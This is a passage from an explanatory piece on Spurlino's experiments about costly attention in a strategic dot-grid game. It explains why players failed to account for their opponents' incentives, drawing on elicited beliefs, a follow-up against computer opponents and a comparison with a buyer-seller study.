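Pooling may again be part of the reason. If half the players had a κ of 10 and half a κ of 62, their average accuracy in the first part would still be 84 per cent. Against an opponent with an easy grid, they should accept 82 per cent of good deals and 42 per cent of bad ones, which is closer to what happened. A proper test would estimate each player's κ and use it to predict that player's choices.

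### What people believe about others

The prediction also fails because players ignored their opponents. Spurlino sorted the 100 subjects by how they reacted to the opponent's grid, and 95 fell into a group that hardly reacted. The same subjects' choices depended heavily on their own grids.

An analyst who assumed that players understood their opponents would conclude that attention doesn't respond to incentives. Spurlino tested that assumption by asking subjects how often their opponents had accepted deals of each colour, and paying them for accurate answers. Subjects greatly underestimated how much an easy grid helps other people. On average, they thought that opponents with easy grids accepted good deals about 26 percentage points more often than bad ones, when the true gap was about 50. For hard grids, their average estimate of the gap was almost exactly right, at about 15 points.

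In a second experiment, 40 new subjects played against computers that copied the average behaviour of the human players, and Spurlino told them exactly how often each computer accepted deals of each colour. These subjects did adjust, accepting fewer deals against the computer that imitated a player with an easy grid, although the difference wasn't significant for bad deals when their own grid was easy. This is good evidence that the first group misjudged the stakes and could have responded to them.

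Spurlino contrasts these results with a 2024 experiment by David Almog and Daniel Martin, in which a seller knows the quality of a good and a buyer has to study it. The buyers adjusted their attention sensibly to the seller's incentives to deceive them. Spurlino's explanation is that a buyer has to predict only what an informed seller will do, whereas the players in the dot game had to predict how much someone else would learn. An information cost can therefore help predict play in a game, but only when combined with a realistic account of what the players believe about one another.

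Asking about beliefs could also help with the simple guess. Subjects who say they are 95 per cent sure the state is 49 and then bet on 51 have probably made a mistake when betting, while those who say 55 per cent have learned little. Their answers could also show whether they learned something that didn't change their bets, and whether they took in the prior.

Paying people for accurate answers gives them another reason to look at the balls. Spurlino dealt with a similar problem by running every combination of grids twice and asking about beliefs only the second time. An experimenter could do the same with the balls to see whether accuracy changes once the questions begin.
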